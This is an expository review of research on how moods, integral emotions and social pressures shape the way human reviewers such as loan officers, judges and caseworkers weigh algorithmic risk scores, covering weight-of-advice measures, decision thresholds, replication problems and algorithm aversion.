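# How emotions and social pressures shape the way people interpret algorithmic recommendations

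## What a person does when reading a model's output

Algorithmic decision aids are statistical models that help a person make a decision about a case, such as whether to grant a loan, whether to release an arrested person before trial, or which drug to try first. Organisations usually leave the final decision to the person. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a paper on how to test such aids in pretrial hearings, describes this as by far the most popular arrangement and lists human agency and accountability among the reasons for it. In some fields the law also requires a human reviewer. A model's effect on borrowers or defendants therefore depends on how a person interprets its output, and that person has moods, a boss, and a memory of the last case that went wrong. Psychologists were studying how people take advice from one another long before judges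 were shown risk scores, and much of the research on algorithmic advice borrows their methods.

Suppose a loan officer at a public lender that finances home repairs receives an application for $15,000 for a new roof. After reading the file, she estimates about a 30% chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The next screen shows a score of 50% and, under it, the word "refuse".

The 50% is a prediction, the model's estimate of how likely something is. "Refuse" is a recommendation, an action the software proposes based on the prediction. Someone at the lender chose the cut-off that turns the prediction into a recommendation. The officer is the reviewer, who receives the output and may accept, change or reject it. If she lends anyway, her decision is an override.

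The loan officer first reads the prediction, which includes understanding that 50% is the chance of default, not the share of the money the lender would lose. She combines it with what else she knows, perhaps from a phone call in which the applicant mentioned a new job, and forms her own estimate of the probability of default, say 40%. She then decides by comparing that estimate with a threshold, the level of risk at which she would refuse the loan. Real officers surely don't follow these steps in order, and some decide first and look at the score afterwards. The scheme is still useful because anything that influences the decision must affect at least one of the steps. An anxious officer who starts refusing more loans may have come to think applicants are riskier, or she may judge the risk as she did before but want a wider margin of safety. Better training in reading scores might fix the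 first problem but would not help with the second.

Emotions can affect a person at any of these points. An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated to the decision, such as a quarrel at breakfast. An integral emotion comes from the case, the output or the possible consequences, such as pity for the applicant, alarm at the figure on the screen, or dread of having to explain a default to a supervisor.

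### How far the score moves the belief

Reliance is how far a model's output moves a person's decision. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without adequate checking, while algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Over-reliance alone doesn't prove automation bias, since a person can check bad advice carefully and still accept it. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the French data protection authority, summarises a 2021 experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. When the system's suggestion was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had no system at all. This result shows over-reliance, but not how carefully the clinicians had checked the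 suggestion.

The usual measure of reliance comes from experiments in which a person gives an estimate, sees some advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The loan officer began at 30%, saw the model's estimate of 50% and ended at 40%, so the weight she gave the model's estimate is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5. The weight would have been 0 if she had stayed at 30% and 1 if she had moved to 50%.

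The measure has its gaps. It needs a first estimate, and a reviewer whose software shows the score at the top of the file may never form one. It also misbehaves when the advice nearly matches the first estimate, because the denominator shrinks towards zero and a shift of a point or two produces an enormous ratio, so researchers tend to throw such cases out. And averages can mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the example of someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it whole the other 30%: the mean weight is 0.3, though this person never once compromised. (In their own experiment, where 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange in a display with a machine's help, plain averaging did turn out to be the most common behaviour.)

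The best weight to give a model's estimate depends on how accurate the model and the reviewer are. Suppose neither leans systematically high or low, and their errors are independent, so knowing one's error doesn't help predict the other's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. Some of the errors cancel, so the average has half the error variance (the average squared error) of either estimate alone. If their accuracy differs, the best weight on the model's estimate is the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. For example, if the reviewer's variance is 3 and the model's is 1, the model's estimate gets a weight of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The reviewer's estimate gets the remaining quarter because it still carries some information that the model lacks.

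People mostly give advice less weight than it deserves. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 32% when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Even advisers who sounded good therefore got only about the weight that an equal deserves. This research began with human advisers and later added algorithms. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) gives two common explanations, which can both be true. People anchor on their own first number and adjust too little, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

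Giving advice too little weight does more harm when the adviser is more accurate. A reviewer who gives advice a weight of 0.3 ends up with an error variance of 0.58 if the adviser is equally accurate, where 0.50 was possible. If the adviser is a model with a third of the reviewer's error variance, as above, the reviewer ends up with 1.56, where 0.75 was possible.

The assumption that the officer and the model err independently is shaky. They read the same file, and where both lean on the same credit score they make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, explain that when two probability forecasts rest on separate evidence and point the same way, a plain average is too cautious. If the starting odds are even and two forecasters each arrive at 70%, the combined probability is about 84% when their evidence is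 entirely separate and 70% when it is identical. In the first of the paper's two studies, 241 participants judged tennis teams using two scouts' forecasts. They made more extreme forecasts when the scouts had watched different players, though earlier research mostly found people insensitive to the difference when nobody made it obvious. For the loan officer, 0.5 is only a reference point. She can add what she learned on the phone call, which was not among the model's inputs.

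### What people did with risk scores in Green and Chen's experiments

To give a model's prediction the right weight, people need to know how accurate the model is and how accurate they are themselves. Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people know this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. After quality checks, their sample had 1,156 people who judged criminal defendants and 732 who judged loan applicants, all recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real past cases and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, or that the borrower would default.

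The researchers built the models themselves to resemble the tools that courts and lenders use. Given one defendant who violated the terms of release and one who did not, the pretrial model rated the violator as riskier about two times in three. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 based on their Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. This score rewards people for reporting what they really think. Participants did not have to decide whether to detain a defendant or refuse a loan, so the experiment shows how people form beliefs about risk but not how much risk they would accept when making those decisions.

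Participants fell at random into six conditions. One group saw no score. Another saw the score beside the profile. The other four groups also got the score, with a twist:

- the answer form came already filled in with the model's prediction;
- participants made their own prediction first, then saw the score and revised;
- the score came with a list of the features that pushed it up or down;
- participants learned the true outcome after each case.

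Green and Chen judged the results against three principles. The first, that people should predict better with the algorithm than without it, mostly held. In the pretrial task, the average Brier score (scaled so that higher is better) was 0.750 without the model, 0.774 when people saw its prediction, and 0.782 when they made their own prediction before seeing it. For loans, the scores were 0.757, 0.802 and 0.813. No condition matched the model alone, which scored 0.803 in the pretrial task and 0.823 for loans.

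Making their own prediction first seems to have helped people partly by training them. Even the estimates they made before seeing the model's score for a case were better than the unaided group's. Surprisingly, learning the outcomes did harm, and in the pretrial task people who learned them did no better than people with no model. Outcomes were always yes or no, and after seeing one, many participants began to predict 0% or 100%. The share of pretrial predictions that matched the model fell from 43% on the first case to about 26% afterwards.

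The second principle, reliability, required participants to judge accuracy and to adjust their reliance to the model's performance, and they failed at both. More confident participants did not predict better in any condition, and they predicted worse in two of the loan conditions. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy didn't track its actual accuracy either. Green and Chen measured reliance with something similar to the weight of advice, substituting the unaided group's average for the same case when a participant had given no first estimate. Participants relied on the model more when its prediction was better in only one of the ten combinations of task and condition (loans, with explanations), and in three they relied on it more when its prediction was worse.

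The researchers could test the third principle, fairness, only on defendants, because the loan data didn't include race. The defendants' profiles listed race, although the model didn't use it. When the model's prediction was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their predictions more for black defendants than for white ones in every condition. When participants saw the plain score, they gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The gap shrank to 0.07 when participants made their own predictions first. Participants' final predictions also tended to be higher than the model's for black defendants and lower for white defendants.

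The test of whether participants relied more on the model when it was more accurate is harsher than it looks, because a single case's Brier score depends heavily on luck. If the model gives a defendant a 30% risk, its score is 0.91 when he behaves and 0.51 when he doesn't, and no participant could know in advance which it would be. Some of the failure to follow the model more when it scored better therefore reflects outcomes that no one could have predicted. The racial result doesn't have this weakness, since it compares how far the same kind of advice moved people for two groups.

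Later work supports the benefit of predicting first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses a separate online experiment on re-arrest risk and finds that people relied on the score more appropriately when they had made their own estimate first. The researchers who ran that experiment had seen little difference between showing the score at once and showing it after a first estimate. The racial pattern also has some support outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) cites several studies in which risk scores widened racial gaps in pretrial detention, in part because judges often made harsher decisions about black defendants than about similar white ones.

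*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) found that people rely more on better advisers, but not as much as they should. In the study, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers, one of them 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one 20 points less. Participants lost the most with the best advisers, and telling them how accurate they and the adviser were did not fix the problem. The claim that people don't adjust their reliance therefore looks too strong. The 2019 result may differ because the quality of the advice was harder to see. Green and Chen's participants used a single model whose record varied only with the 40 cases they happened to draw, while Zonca's used clearly different advisers for 54 trials each and saw the right answer every time. A loan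 officer, who learns about a default months later if at all, is probably closer to the 2019 participants.

In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) review 97 studies of decisions with AI that used crowd workers, and warn that pay, rather than the stakes of the decision, can come to motivate participants. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, the bonus on any one defendant was at most five cents. The experiment is a fair test of whether people can read a score, but it is a poor guide to what a judge does when a release might be reported in the newspaper.

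### From belief to action

Back to the loan officer, who now believes that the risk is 40%. Whether she should refuse depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a false alarm, and lending to someone who defaults is a miss. Call her belief p. If she refuses, her expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If she lends, it is p times the cost of a miss. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

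p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The harm from each kind of mistake can be measured in any unit and may include moral harm. Suppose a loan officer at a public lender estimates that an applicant has a 40% chance of defaulting. She thinks a default is three times as bad as turning away a good applicant, so her threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, and she refuses the loan. A colleague makes the same estimate from the same file and score. He thinks a public lender exists to help people whom banks turn down, and he counts the two mistakes as equally bad. His threshold is 50%, so he lends. Neither has misread anything, so reading the score more carefully would not resolve their disagreement.

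A recommendation to refuse a loan also depends on a threshold. If the lender set the cut-off at a 20% chance of default, it has in effect decided that a default is four times as bad as losing a good customer. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation can't separate the model's estimate from the lender's judgment of how bad each mistake is.

The rule also shows why decisions are a crude measure of how much a person relies on advice. The officer gave the advice a weight of 0.5, but her decision stayed the same because her first estimate of 30% was already above her threshold of 25%. If her threshold had been 35%, the same shift in belief would have changed her decision.

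Green and Chen's 2021 study tested whether risk scores change the thresholds people use to make decisions, as well as their estimates of risk. Earlier experiments, including one in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences, had compared decisions made with and without a score. That comparison cannot show whether a score changed people's estimate of risk or their attitude to it. So in May 2020, Green and Chen split 2,140 Mechanical Turk participants into people who predicted risk and people who made decisions, each with or without a score. They used the predictors' average for each case as a stand-in for the deciders' belief about the risk. Half the participants dealt with pretrial release and half with government loans for home improvement. The scores predicted risk but did not recommend an action.

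In the loan task, seeing the risk score cut participants' average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Rejections should have fallen as a result, but they hardly changed (22.1% without the score, 23.1% with it). At a perceived risk of 30%, the fitted chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it, which suggests that people who saw the score rejected applicants at a lower level of perceived risk. In the pretrial task, people who saw the score became more sensitive to risk, detaining fewer defendants at a perceived risk of 30% and more at 60%. Participants didn't seem to notice these changes; those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

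Another possible explanation for the loan result is that the deciders paid less attention to the score, because they got a flat fee while predictors could earn a bonus for accuracy. The deciders' beliefs would then have stayed closer to the unaided 38.5%, and their rejections would not have changed either. The steeper pretrial curve might come partly from the score pulling scattered beliefs closer together, which makes decisions line up better with the average belief even if nobody's threshold moves. Green and Chen report that their data rule out one such alternative, that the score merely made people surer of their estimates, but they still inferred the deciders' beliefs from other people's answers. The evidence for a moved threshold is therefore good but not conclusive, though the experiment does show that better predictions need not lead to the decisions one would expect from them.

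Asking every participant for both a probability and a decision would let researchers match each person's belief to their decision. Green and Chen decided against this because asking about risk makes people think about it, even if they never see a score. Researchers who want to know whether fear or blame changes what reviewers believe, or only what they are willing to tolerate, must also choose between possibly influencing decisions by asking both questions and being unable to match each belief to a decision.

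## Moods that have nothing to do with the decision

Suppose the loan officer has a furious argument with her landlord an hour before she opens the roof-repair file. The argument has no bearing on the applicant or the model, so it shouldn't affect how she uses the 50%. Psychologists can test fairly cleanly whether such incidental emotions matter by randomly assigning people to different moods, giving everyone the same case and advice, and comparing their answers. An effect would be a problem for lenders, because a loan decision would then depend partly on the officer's mood, and nothing in the file would show it.

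### How a mood could get into a judgement

People may use their feelings as information, an idea the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed in the 1980s. On this account, a person judging something checks how she feels about it, but she doesn't always know where the feeling came from. Schwarz and Clore found that moods caused by the day's weather were associated with how satisfied people felt with their lives. Similarly, an officer who is still cross about her landlord might look at an algorithm's score, notice an unpleasant feeling and conclude that the score is wrong. She should therefore give advice more weight in any pleasant mood and less in any unpleasant one. The effect should shrink once she realises that the landlord caused the feeling.

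The affect infusion model, which Joseph Forgas set out in 1995, describes when moods affect judgment. Mood affects people little when they can recall a ready-made answer or badly want a particular conclusion. It affects them more when they guess quickly from gut feeling, or when they must build an answer out of several pieces of information, because mood influences which pieces come to mind. This implies that mood should affect how people judge advice most when the aid is unfamiliar and the case is hard, and hardly at all when an officer reads a score they have seen every day for six years. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, also argue that how emotion changes attitudes depends on how hard people think. When people think little, their attitudes move in the direction of the feeling.

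Appraisal theory distinguishes between moods that are equally unpleasant. It holds that an emotion comes with a reading of the situation, including how certain things are and who is responsible. Anger brings certainty and the sense that somebody else is at fault, while fear brings uncertainty. Richter, Schütze and colleagues (2025) note in *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* that happiness, like anger, goes with certainty. An angry officer should therefore feel sure of her own 30% and dismiss the model's advice, whereas a frightened one should doubt herself and rely on it. Fear could also change her belief or her threshold directly, whatever weight she gives the advice.

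Who is responsible matters because advice comes from someone. Gratitude and anger usually concern what another person did, and Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer earlier found that people carried these emotions over into judgements about other people, but did not carry over guilt or pride, which concern oneself. *Emotions in advice taking* (2014) reports five experiments on this idea, with gratitude, pride, anger and shame. An emotion's effect on the use of advice depended on the combination of how pleasant it was and whether it focused on oneself or others. The emotions had this effect by changing how able the adviser seemed.

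For advice from a person, the predictions come out roughly like this:

| Mood | Feelings as information | Appraisal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | more weight on advice | more weight |
| Anger | less | less |
| Fear | less | more |
| Pride | more | less, since it raises confidence in oneself |

Forgas's model predicts effects in much the same directions as the middle column, but mainly on hard, unfamiliar tasks. Because the directions are so similar, an experiment with only gratitude and anger can show that moods matter but not why.

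### Gratitude, anger and a stranger's guess

*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) reports two such experiments. In the first, 109 business undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University guessed the weights of three people from photographs. They then watched a film clip of under four minutes, supposedly for a separate study of imagination. One group saw a man treated unfairly, another saw a man receive an unexpected favour from his co-workers, and a third saw fish on the Great Barrier Reef. The first two groups then wrote about their clips, while the third wrote about their daily activities. Everyone guessed the three weights again, this time with the guesses of "another participant" on the screen. The researchers had made up these guesses by raising or lowering the true weights by 2 to 10 pounds.

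The second experiment repeated this with 107 people, mostly students, who were paid $7 each. It added ten questions about how much they trusted the other participant, whom they knew only as Participant 11.

The average weight of advice in each group was:

| Mood | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Grateful people also trusted Participant 11 much more, averaging 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 in the neutral group and 2.4 in the angry group. When the statistical model included trust, the gap between grateful and angry people in the weight they gave the advice fell from 0.34 to 0.12. Gino and Schweitzer concluded that moods change how people use advice mostly by changing how much they trust the adviser.

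If the same numbers held for the loan officer, who starts at 30% and sees a score of 50%, her final estimate would be about 33% when angry, 35% when neutral and 41% when grateful. If she refused loans above 38%, she would refuse this one only when grateful.

Gratitude also made people more accurate. In the first experiment, the grateful group's final guesses missed by 13.6 pounds on average, against 17.3 in the neutral group and 19.4 in the angry one. Gratitude helped because the advice was good. Participants' first guesses missed by about 23 pounds and the advice by 10 at most, so by the error-variance formula the best weight on the advice was around 0.9. Even the grateful group used the advice too little. With bad advice, the same trust would have made their guesses worse, as Gino and Schweitzer point out. Anger's effect on accuracy is less clear, because in the first experiment the angry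 group's guesses improved by 4.7 pounds after the advice and the neutral group's by 4.5.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. In Gino and Schweitzer's experiments, a short film and a few minutes of writing produced a gap of more than 30 points between angry and grateful people who got identical advice. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, advisers who sounded good got only 16 percentage points more weight than advisers who sounded poor. A film and some writing could matter twice as much as the adviser's apparent quality, but that would be surprising.

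### The missing data and the attempts to repeat the result

Another reason for caution is that in June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University placed Francesca Gino on administrative leave and asked journals to retract four articles she had co-authored, because of concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her co-authors, including Schweitzer, then set up Many Co-Authors, a website that collects what her co-authors know about the data behind all their joint papers.

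On the Many Co-Authors website, Schweitzer answered three questions about the 2008 paper *Blinded By Anger Or Feeling The Love*. He reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. The site posts co-authors' answers without vetting them. Readers therefore have only the published numbers to go on, and the case for those numbers depends on whether other people get the same result. None of this shows that anyone altered the data for this paper.

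*Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator* (Kalker, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, comes close to a replication. Kalker analysed answers from 151 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who guessed people's weights from five photographs. Instead of watching a film, they wrote at least 300 characters about an event that had made them grateful or angry, or about a normal day. The "advice" was the true weight of the person in the photograph. Kalker also told the grateful and angry groups to imagine that the advice came from the person in their story. This tied the emotion more closely to the advice than a film would, which should, if anything, have made the effect bigger.

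The weights were 0.31 for gratitude, 0.29 for the neutral group and 0.28 for anger, and the differences were not statistically significant. The neutral group is a poor baseline because its members reported feeling about as much gratitude as neutrality. This doesn't affect the comparison between gratitude and anger, because those two groups reported very different feelings. Kalker's reported averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.10 for the gap between their weights. The gaps Gino and Schweitzer found, 0.38 and 0.34, are far outside that range. Kalker interpreted the order of the three groups as a tendency in line with the earlier work, but in an analysis of individual ratings, people who reported more anger took slightly more advice.

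Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2026), in *Age, anger, and gratitude*, tried again with 132 adults, recruited online in three age groups. They expected older people, who put more effort into managing their emotions, to rely more on advice when an emotion needed managing. Participants recalled an event that had made them angry or grateful, or a neutral event, and then made estimates with advice. The recall task failed to produce the intended emotions, so the researchers could not test their idea, and the study can't count as a failed replication. They looked instead at how positive participants' overall mood was, which did not correlate with how much advice they took. However, people in a better mood tended to rate the advice as more accurate, and people who rated it as more accurate took more of it.

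The 2014 experiments on gratitude, pride, anger and shame remain the best evidence that emotions affect how people use human advice. They used several ways of producing emotions and several measures of advice-taking. The claim that a passing mood can double the weight people give to advice has much weaker support.

### Moods and an X-ray screening aid

Merritt (2011), in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, tested how mood affects people's responses to an automated adviser. Participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or a bad mood and then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. At five points Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the system, and how accurate they thought the system and they themselves were.

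Happier people trusted and liked the system more throughout the task. Early on, liking was the only one of these measures that predicted reliance, and later trust predicted it. People's estimates of the machine's accuracy and of their own had no direct effect on reliance at any point. Merritt concluded that reliance on machines may be less rational than researchers had assumed, and suggested that putting people in a good mood, which is easy to do, could help them accept a new system. For a lender this would carry risks as well as benefits, because liking a system is not evidence that it works.

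Merritt could assign the clips but not how much people liked the machine, so the link from liking to reliance is a correlation, though a sensible one. The analysis also included people's measured feelings, which may reflect more than the clip. Dorison and colleagues (2020), describing a general model of emotion in decisions by Jennifer Lerner and others, distinguish current emotions from dispositional emotion, a lasting tendency to feel one way. A cheerful person may well report happiness, like the machine and trust it, whichever clip she saw. That would also explain why happiness still mattered late in the task, when the clip's effect should have worn off.

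Fifteen years later, in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (2026), Lei Shirase reported a broader test, run under Merritt's supervision at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear in participants, who then worked with an X-ray screening aid that made some errors. The inductions produced some of the emotions, but emotions were not significantly related to trust in the aid or reliance on it. Propensity to trust, a stable trait, strongly predicted how much people trusted the aid at the start.

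*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023) is consistent with Merritt's earlier result, for assistants in partly automated cars. However, "affective trust" means the part of trust that rests on feeling, and a driver may feel warmly towards an assistant without handing it more decisions. Richter and colleagues' finding is closer to the other result in the pair. They tested whether moods change how people take in a machine's explanation. Participants first spent five minutes reliving something that had frightened them or made them happy. A character on a screen then assessed how much risk each participant liked to take, recommended a choice in a lottery with real payoffs, and went through the reasons one by one.

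In a study of 24 students, Richter and colleagues found a borderline effect of mood on how well people understood the reasons. Their report on 43 people later in 2025 found no effect on understanding or on how many reasons people remembered, except that frightened people understood less when they thought they had caught the system in an error. The happy group in the later report felt calmer than the frightened group but no more pleasant, so the comparison is between calm and agitated people.

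### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how hard it is to put strangers in a mood. The recall task failed in Leon's study and half failed in Richter's. A failure to induce the mood can't easily explain Kalker's result, because Kalker's grateful participants rated their gratitude at 6.4 out of 8, higher than the 5.5 that Gino and Schweitzer got with a film. But Kalker's ratings may mislead, because Kalker asked how the event in the story had made people feel. Someone can truthfully answer "very grateful" about a day ten years ago while feeling little during the experiment. A film affects people's mood as they watch, and both the 2008 and the 2011 experiments used films. However, Shirase did induce some of the emotions, and they still had no detectable effect.

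Moods also fade, and asking about them can make them fade faster, since people who have just named a feeling are less likely to mistake it for a judgment of something else. For this reason, Gino and Schweitzer asked their main questions about the film's effect after the last estimate. Their participants had to stay angry through only three photographs, whereas a caseworker would have to stay angry through a morning of files for the same effect to matter much.

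With 50 people in a group and the spread of answers that Kalker found, an experiment will usually detect a difference of 0.1 in the weight of advice but will often miss one of 0.05. Kalker's null result is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the 2008 one, but weak evidence against a small one. For the loan officer, whose estimate is 20 points from the model's, a difference of 0.05 in weight would move her belief by one percentage point, which matters only if she was already at her threshold. An effect that small could still matter across a whole lender if the moods of many officers moved together.

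Stable differences between people probably matter more than passing moods. Besides Shirase's result for propensity to trust, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, found in three studies with 793 people that those high in agency, meaning self-assertive and achievement-minded, took less advice because they thought themselves more competent. Such traits don't rule out an effect of mood, but they add noise that can hide it in a small sample. They may also make the effect smaller. Someone with a settled opinion of machines has already decided how to treat the score before she sees it, and moods should matter least in that situation, according to Forgas's model. A lender that wanted to know why some officers ignore the score would learn more from their habits over a year than from their mood on a given day.

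Moods may affect how people take advice from other people but have little effect on how they take advice from machines. Gino and Schweitzer measured trust with questions such as whether Participant 11 would repay a $40 loan or post an important letter. Someone angry at an unfair man may naturally wonder about the next man's motives, but an X-ray aid has no motives, so under appraisal theory one would expect the anger not to carry over to it. *Trust in automation*, an influential review by Lee and See (2004), makes it plausible that moods affect trust in machines too. It cites many studies in which people responded to computers socially, and argues that feeling as well as analysis shapes trust in a machine. It also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust an aid and still not use it because she has no time. A mood could therefore change how warmly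 people talk about a machine without changing their decisions.

None of the experiments above can settle this, because none put people in a mood and then gave half of them advice from a human and the other half the same advice from a machine. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues came closest to the adviser comparison in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*. Their participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they underused both. An experiment that added moods to that design, induced by a film rather than a memory and with a few hundred people in each group, would be much more informative than another small study of gratitude.

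Stress is the mood judges and caseworkers are most likely to be in when they read an algorithm's recommendation, but it is also the mood with the least evidence. The closest these experiments come is having people recall a frightening event for five minutes, which is not much like working through a backlog of forty files. Feelings-as-information theory and appraisal theory predict different effects of fear, so the direction of any effect is also uncertain. The limited evidence on AI advice suggests that arousal, meaning how keyed up a person is, matters more than how pleasant the mood is, since agitated and calm people seem to respond to different kinds of explanation.

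There is also little evidence that a system can use explanations or prompts to stop a mood from biasing people's decisions. *Human Factors in XAI* (Lammert, 2025), a Paderborn University dissertation on emotion and AI advice, includes an experiment on explanations meant to counter the effect of an induced emotion before a risky choice. Richter and colleagues describe an attempt of this kind in which an explicit prompt changed people's emotions but was too weak to remove the bias from their decisions.

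## Feelings about the case, the machine and its mistakes

Integral emotions, such as dread of a default or irritation at a score that was badly wrong last month, are harder to study than moods. Making a case more frightening in an experiment usually changes its facts too, and a reviewer who stops using an aid after a mistake may be annoyed with it or may simply have learned something about its accuracy. So it matters whether researchers measured a feeling or inferred one from what people did.

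### Dread and small probabilities

Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and their colleagues gave the name "affect heuristic" to the habit of judging risks and benefits by how good or bad something feels. People tend to rate the things they like as useful and safe, and the things they dislike as neither. In experiments that Finucane and colleagues published in 2000, telling people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their ratings of its risk, although they had learned nothing about the risk. If loan officers work this way, an officer who warms to an applicant will think a default less likely and be less bothered by the prospect of one, and the model's score can correct only the estimate of likelihood.

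In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued that the emotion a person feels while deciding often differs from her own assessment of the risk, and that when the two differ, the emotion often determines what she does. Most theories of choice assume instead that people work out how likely and how bad each outcome is and then combine the two. On Loewenstein and colleagues' view, a reviewer can correctly tell you that the risk is 2% and still act as if it were much higher, partly because fear depends on how vividly she can picture the outcome, and she pictures the same house fire whether the risk is 2% or 6%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the extreme form "probability neglect", in which people fix on the bad outcome and hardly consider how likely it is.

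The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

As the chance went from 1% to 99%, the price rose 18-fold for money but less than doubled for the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee inferred the role of dread from these prices, without giving anyone a shock. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave people real shocks and had them choose between lotteries with different chances of receiving one. The participants weighted probabilities in much the same way as people in earlier studies of ordinary lotteries. This weighting is still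 distorted, since people generally give small chances too much weight, but it is far from ignoring probability.

To see what neglect would cost, take a child-protection caseworker with a model that predicts serious injury to a child. She has 100 families at a 2% risk and 100 at 6%. Suppose that an investigation always prevents the injury, and that she counts a missed injury as 24 times as bad as a needless investigation. By the rule for thresholds, she should investigate above 1 / (1 + 24), or 4%. So she should leave the first group alone and investigate the second. In units of one needless investigation, the costs are:

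| | Investigate | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 families at 2% | 98 | 2 × 24 = 48 |
| 100 families at 6% | 94 | 6 × 24 = 144 |

The right policy, investigating only the 6% group, costs 48 + 94 = 142. If the thought of an injured child makes 2% and 6% feel alike, she will treat both groups the same way, and the cost will be 192 whether she investigates everyone or no one. She can make this mistake even if she can repeat both figures correctly.

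A milder distortion can have the same result. Under the formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to choices about losing money, a 2% chance carries a weight of about 6%, and a 6% chance about 12%. A caseworker who weighted risks this way would notice that the 6% group was in more danger, but she would still investigate everyone because both weights are above 4%.

None of these experiments gave people a model's score, and a score might help. In Green and Chen's 2021 pretrial task, people who saw a score became more sensitive to differences in risk. But those risks were often far above 6%. The participants were also imagining a missed court date or a new arrest, which few people dread as much as an injury to a child.

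### What people learn from a machine's error

Researchers have mostly studied feelings about the machine itself through algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when both make the same mistake. For example, most drivers forgive themselves for choosing a bad route, but they may be put off a GPS device that makes the same mistake.

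"Algorithm Aversion" reports five studies with 2,367 people in all. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer and used application data to forecast how past business students had ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use only the model's forecasts or only their own for ten more students, with a bonus of $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

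Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's were off by 23 percentile points on average and their own by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not, and this included those who had seen it outperform them. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. The effect was weaker in a task about airline passenger numbers, where the model's error was about half the participants'.

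Dietvorst and colleagues asked about confidence and beliefs, and the nearest they came to emotion was one open question about people's "thoughts and feelings" about the model. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed. Dislike of the model is therefore an inference, and some of the results suggest that people were simply learning. In the largest airline study, participants estimated how many of the 50 US states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

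| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen no forecasts | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Estimate by people who had seen that forecaster's results | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People began with far too high expectations of the model and lowered them, though not by enough. They halved their ratings of both the model and themselves, so on this measure they were no harsher on the machine. They still thought the model was the better forecaster.

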